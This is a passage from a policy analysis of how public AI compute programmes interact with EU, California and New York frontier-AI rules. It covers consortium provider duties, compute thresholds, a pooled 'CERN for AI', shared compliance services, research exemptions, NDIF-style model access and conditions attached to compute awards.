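According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts. The computing centre is not the provider merely because the model was trained on its machine. New York similarly does not treat companies that only host other people's models as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A centre that joins the project as a full partner could still share the responsibility.

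The table lists the consortium's main duties for the larger model and what the centre could contribute.

| The consortium must | The computing centre could provide |
|---|---|
| notify the Commission and estimate the training compute | records of chips and hours used |
| keep technical documentation, even if the model is open | details of the hardware and its energy use |
| evaluate the model and try to make it misbehave | computing time after training, and perhaps testing staff |
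| assess and reduce systemic risks | advice, but not the decisions |
| track and report serious incidents | reports of break-ins at the centre |
| protect the model and the physical infrastructure | most of the physical and network security |

Security is the hardest duty to divide. The consortium is responsible for protecting the machine that holds its model, but it doesn't control the building, the network or the other users' accounts, so it would need a contract that sets out what the centre must do. If the consortium plans to publish the model, theft matters mainly before release, when the tests might still reveal a reason not to publish.

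The duties also outlast the compute allocation, which typically runs for a year or less. Someone has to track incidents for as long as the model is on the market, but a coordinator whose grant has ended may have no staff left to do this. The coordinator also can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

The consortium could avoid the extra duties by persuading the Commission, with evidence such as benchmark results, that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It would have a good case, since Apertus, trained with just over half as much compute as the consortium's model, scored well below even GPT-4 on a test of general knowledge. But the duties would apply while the Commission considered the evidence, and to escape them the consortium would have to show that its model does not compete at the frontier.

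### Escaping the rules without competing

California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Thresholds generally spare public projects too. As long as the thresholds are set above the size of publicly supported projects, rules about large training runs give leading developers no direct cost advantage over those projects. But the exempt projects are much smaller than the ones that pay for compliance, so the exemption does little for competition at the frontier.

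Falling compute requirements could change this. If requirements fall sixfold each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in December 2025 will take less than 10^25 by spring 2027. At the slower rate that Patel and Han measured for public methods, that would take until around summer 2029. A public project could then produce a model as capable as an earlier frontier one without triggering the presumption of systemic risk.

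The leading companies would benefit from the same progress, so the public project would be exempt but still behind. Even if Kaplan is right that runs below 10^26 FLOP could be enough to stay at the frontier, the exemption would not favour public teams, because neither a company nor a team using JUPITER would have duties under the California or New York laws for such a model.

Today's exemption for such models is unlikely to last long, so a public project shouldn't rely on it. The Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP and must adjust the threshold when technology requires it. SB 53 also includes a finding that models from smaller companies may later pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary.

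### One machine for a single mission

Some people want governments to pool their money in a "CERN for AI", named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed one in 2017. The European Commission has compared its gigafactories to CERN, but a closer equivalent would have one site, one staff and one research programme.

The best argument for pooling is that it would pay for experiments as well as a final run. At Stargate Abilene's cost per chip, the €10 billion of public money that the gigafactories may receive would build a single site with about 370,000 H100-equivalents. The site could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in eight days and spend the rest of the year on research. It would have about 40% of the capacity that OpenAI may have been using for research at the end of 2025. One team could handle compliance, which would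 take up a tiny part of the site's budget.

This is the only design here that might put a public developer near the frontier. But the estimate doesn't cover salaries or electricity, and the companies will have grown by the time such a site opens. The chips would also need replacing every few years. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first ran it in 2008, which would be too slow for AI hardware.

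Sharing a leading AI model would also be politically harder than sharing CERN's discoveries, which have little direct commercial value. The model would have commercial and military uses, and the members would have to agree on who could use it, who could sell it and whether to publish it. The startups and university groups that would otherwise have shared the machine would get less time on it.

A narrower mission would reduce some of these problems. A pooled laboratory could concentrate on how large models work or how to make them safe, and publish its findings. It would still need large runs, but it wouldn't have to beat OpenAI's latest product to be worth the money.

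### Compliance as part of the service

Besides supplying chips, a computing centre could keep the records its users need for compute estimates, provide a secure section of the machine, maintain standard safety tests and employ people who know the law. Projects would then share costs that each would otherwise pay alone. If compliance costs $2 million per model and ten projects can share $1.5 million of the work, each pays $650,000.

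This seems the most practical way for public compute to relieve legal burdens. EU centres already help startups adapt their code, and the same staff could help them prepare a training-data summary. At present a basic service would be more useful than a full one, because many public projects exceed 10^23 FLOP but the models described so far are all below 10^25. Demand for the full service could grow if large gigafactories open, since one of them could perform 10^25 FLOP in only three days.

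The centre could do the work but probably couldn't take over the legal responsibility. If its tests missed a serious risk, the Commission would still pursue the provider, which might then sue the centre. To protect itself, the centre might promise very little in its contracts. It would also have a conflict of interest if it tested models whose success it wanted to advertise, so an outside body should probably do the most important evaluations.

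A centre also cannot currently offer legal certainty. If the EU had an official technical standard for general-purpose models, the law would presume that a model meeting it complied. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write one. Providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, but this doesn't create the same presumption. A consortium could buy the full service, follow the code and still face questions about whether it had done enough to comply.

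The July 2026 amendments created a possible template for this kind of help. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the Commission's AI Office run a sandbox, a programme in which firms develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision, and gives smaller firms priority. The sandbox covers certain AI systems, which are products built on models, but not the models themselves. Extending it to general-purpose models trained on public machines would help a consortium much more.

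### Research exemptions

New York has gone furthest in exempting public research. Its law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research, and also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of research institutions with a publicly supported computing centre. The law defines "person" to include companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so a government laboratory that trained a frontier model would probably not count as a frontier developer.

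The argument for such exemptions is that universities have less money for compliance and less reason to release an unsafe product for profit. If a professor drops a project because of the paperwork, the public loses findings that a company might never have published. An exemption costs the government almost nothing, unlike a legal team at every computing centre.

But a model doesn't become safer because a university trained it. Thieves could still steal it, and anyone could misuse it after release. A company might also do its riskiest development through a university partner and take over the model later. New York reduces this risk somewhat by exempting universities only for academic research, but its exemption for Empire AI has no such limit. That exemption covers the consortium and not its users, so a startup that trained a model on Empire AI's machine could still be a frontier developer.

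For now, New York's exemption has little effect on public compute. Horizon would need 290 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so few American academics can use a public machine large enough for the exemption to matter. The EU's sole-purpose exemption affects much smaller models, but it ends when a project starts to serve customers. It therefore does little for startups, and may not do much for a university that wants other people to use its model.

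A better exemption might depend on what a developer does with the model. A legislature could require basic security from the start, but postpone the other duties while the model stays on a secure public machine and apply them before release. This would make it cheaper to study a large model without making it cheaper to release a dangerous one. Article 2(8) of the AI Act already does something similar by excluding research before a model reaches the market. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, the Commission's guidelines apply duties from the start of pretraining, so a consortium that intends to release its model can't safely postpone compliance until just before release.

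### Access to models instead of machines

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an NSF-funded project led by Northeastern University, runs large open models on shared chips so that researchers can study how the models work internally. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which of the model's internal values to record or change. NDIF's software sends these instructions to a server, which runs the model and returns the results, so the researcher doesn't have to load the model on a local machine.

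Sharing the model saves a lot of hardware. If 50 groups each loaded their own copy of a trillion-parameter model, which takes 13 GPUs, they would need 650 GPUs. If each group runs experiments for only a few hours a week, they could share one or two copies. The users also train nothing, so they stay far below any compute threshold. NDIF can therefore remove the hardware cost and most of the legal burden for independent research.

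NDIF's main limitation is that it depends on developers releasing their models, which rules out Anthropic's and OpenAI's best ones. It also can't help anyone who needs to train a model.

Governments could extend the idea to closed models. A company would place a copy on a secure public machine, researchers would send in approved experiments, and only the results would leave. Outsiders could then learn more about the model than its answers reveal, without getting the model itself. Companies would have good reason to object, because detailed internal measurements could reveal trade secrets or help someone copy the model. The operator could limit how much data each experiment returns, but this would rule out some useful research.

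Few companies would agree to this voluntarily, so it would probably require a law or a deal that gives them something they want. The Commission's new power to evaluate models gives it some leverage. A secure public machine would be a sensible place to run these evaluations, especially if independent researchers could help design them.

### More developers to oversee, and conditions on access

If public compute programmes strengthen competition at the frontier, they could make AI harder to govern. Every additional frontier developer has models to secure, staff who might leak them and commercial reasons to release them quickly. Suppose each developer has an independent 2% chance a year of losing a dangerous model to thieves. The yearly chance of at least one theft is then about 10% with five developers and about 18% with ten. These percentages are invented, but adding developers raises the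 chance of theft unless the newcomers also make the others more careful.

Newcomers could have that effect if they published better safety methods or gave customers a more trustworthy alternative, but they could also speed up the race. Small awards for scrutiny raise this problem much less, because they let more people check frontier models without creating new ones. NDIF is easier to justify on safety grounds than a pooled machine that aims to match the leading companies.

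Public operators have one advantage over regulators because they can set conditions before a project starts. A committee that awards 8.3 million GPU-hours knows that the user could cross the EU's threshold. It could release half the hours first and the rest after the user passes a security review. It could also require tests before publication or prohibit certain uses. These conditions can apply to projects far below any legal threshold, such as a small protein-design model that might also help someone design a toxin.

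Such conditions work only while the user needs the machine. Unless its contract restricts later use, a startup can download its finished model and continue training it on a private cloud. If the conditions are too strict, the companies that most need oversight will rent chips elsewhere, and the public programme will mainly supervise cautious academics. For the same reason, short awards need only light conditions, while an operator can ask for much more in return for several million free hours.

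Conditions can also threaten independence. A government that supports a national AI company might refuse time to researchers who want to expose flaws in its products, or stall their proposals in security reviews. Published criteria, outside reviewers and a right of appeal would make this harder.

Some existing conditions on public compute could make a dangerous model more likely to spread. NAIRR expects research projects to share their results openly, which is normally a good rule for publicly funded work. But if a team discovered that its model gave detailed help with biological weapons, publishing the model would be a mistake. Once an independent reviewer had confirmed the danger, the programme could let the team withhold the model and publish a description of the problem instead. Without that review, a startup could use safety as an excuse to keep a publicly funded model private.
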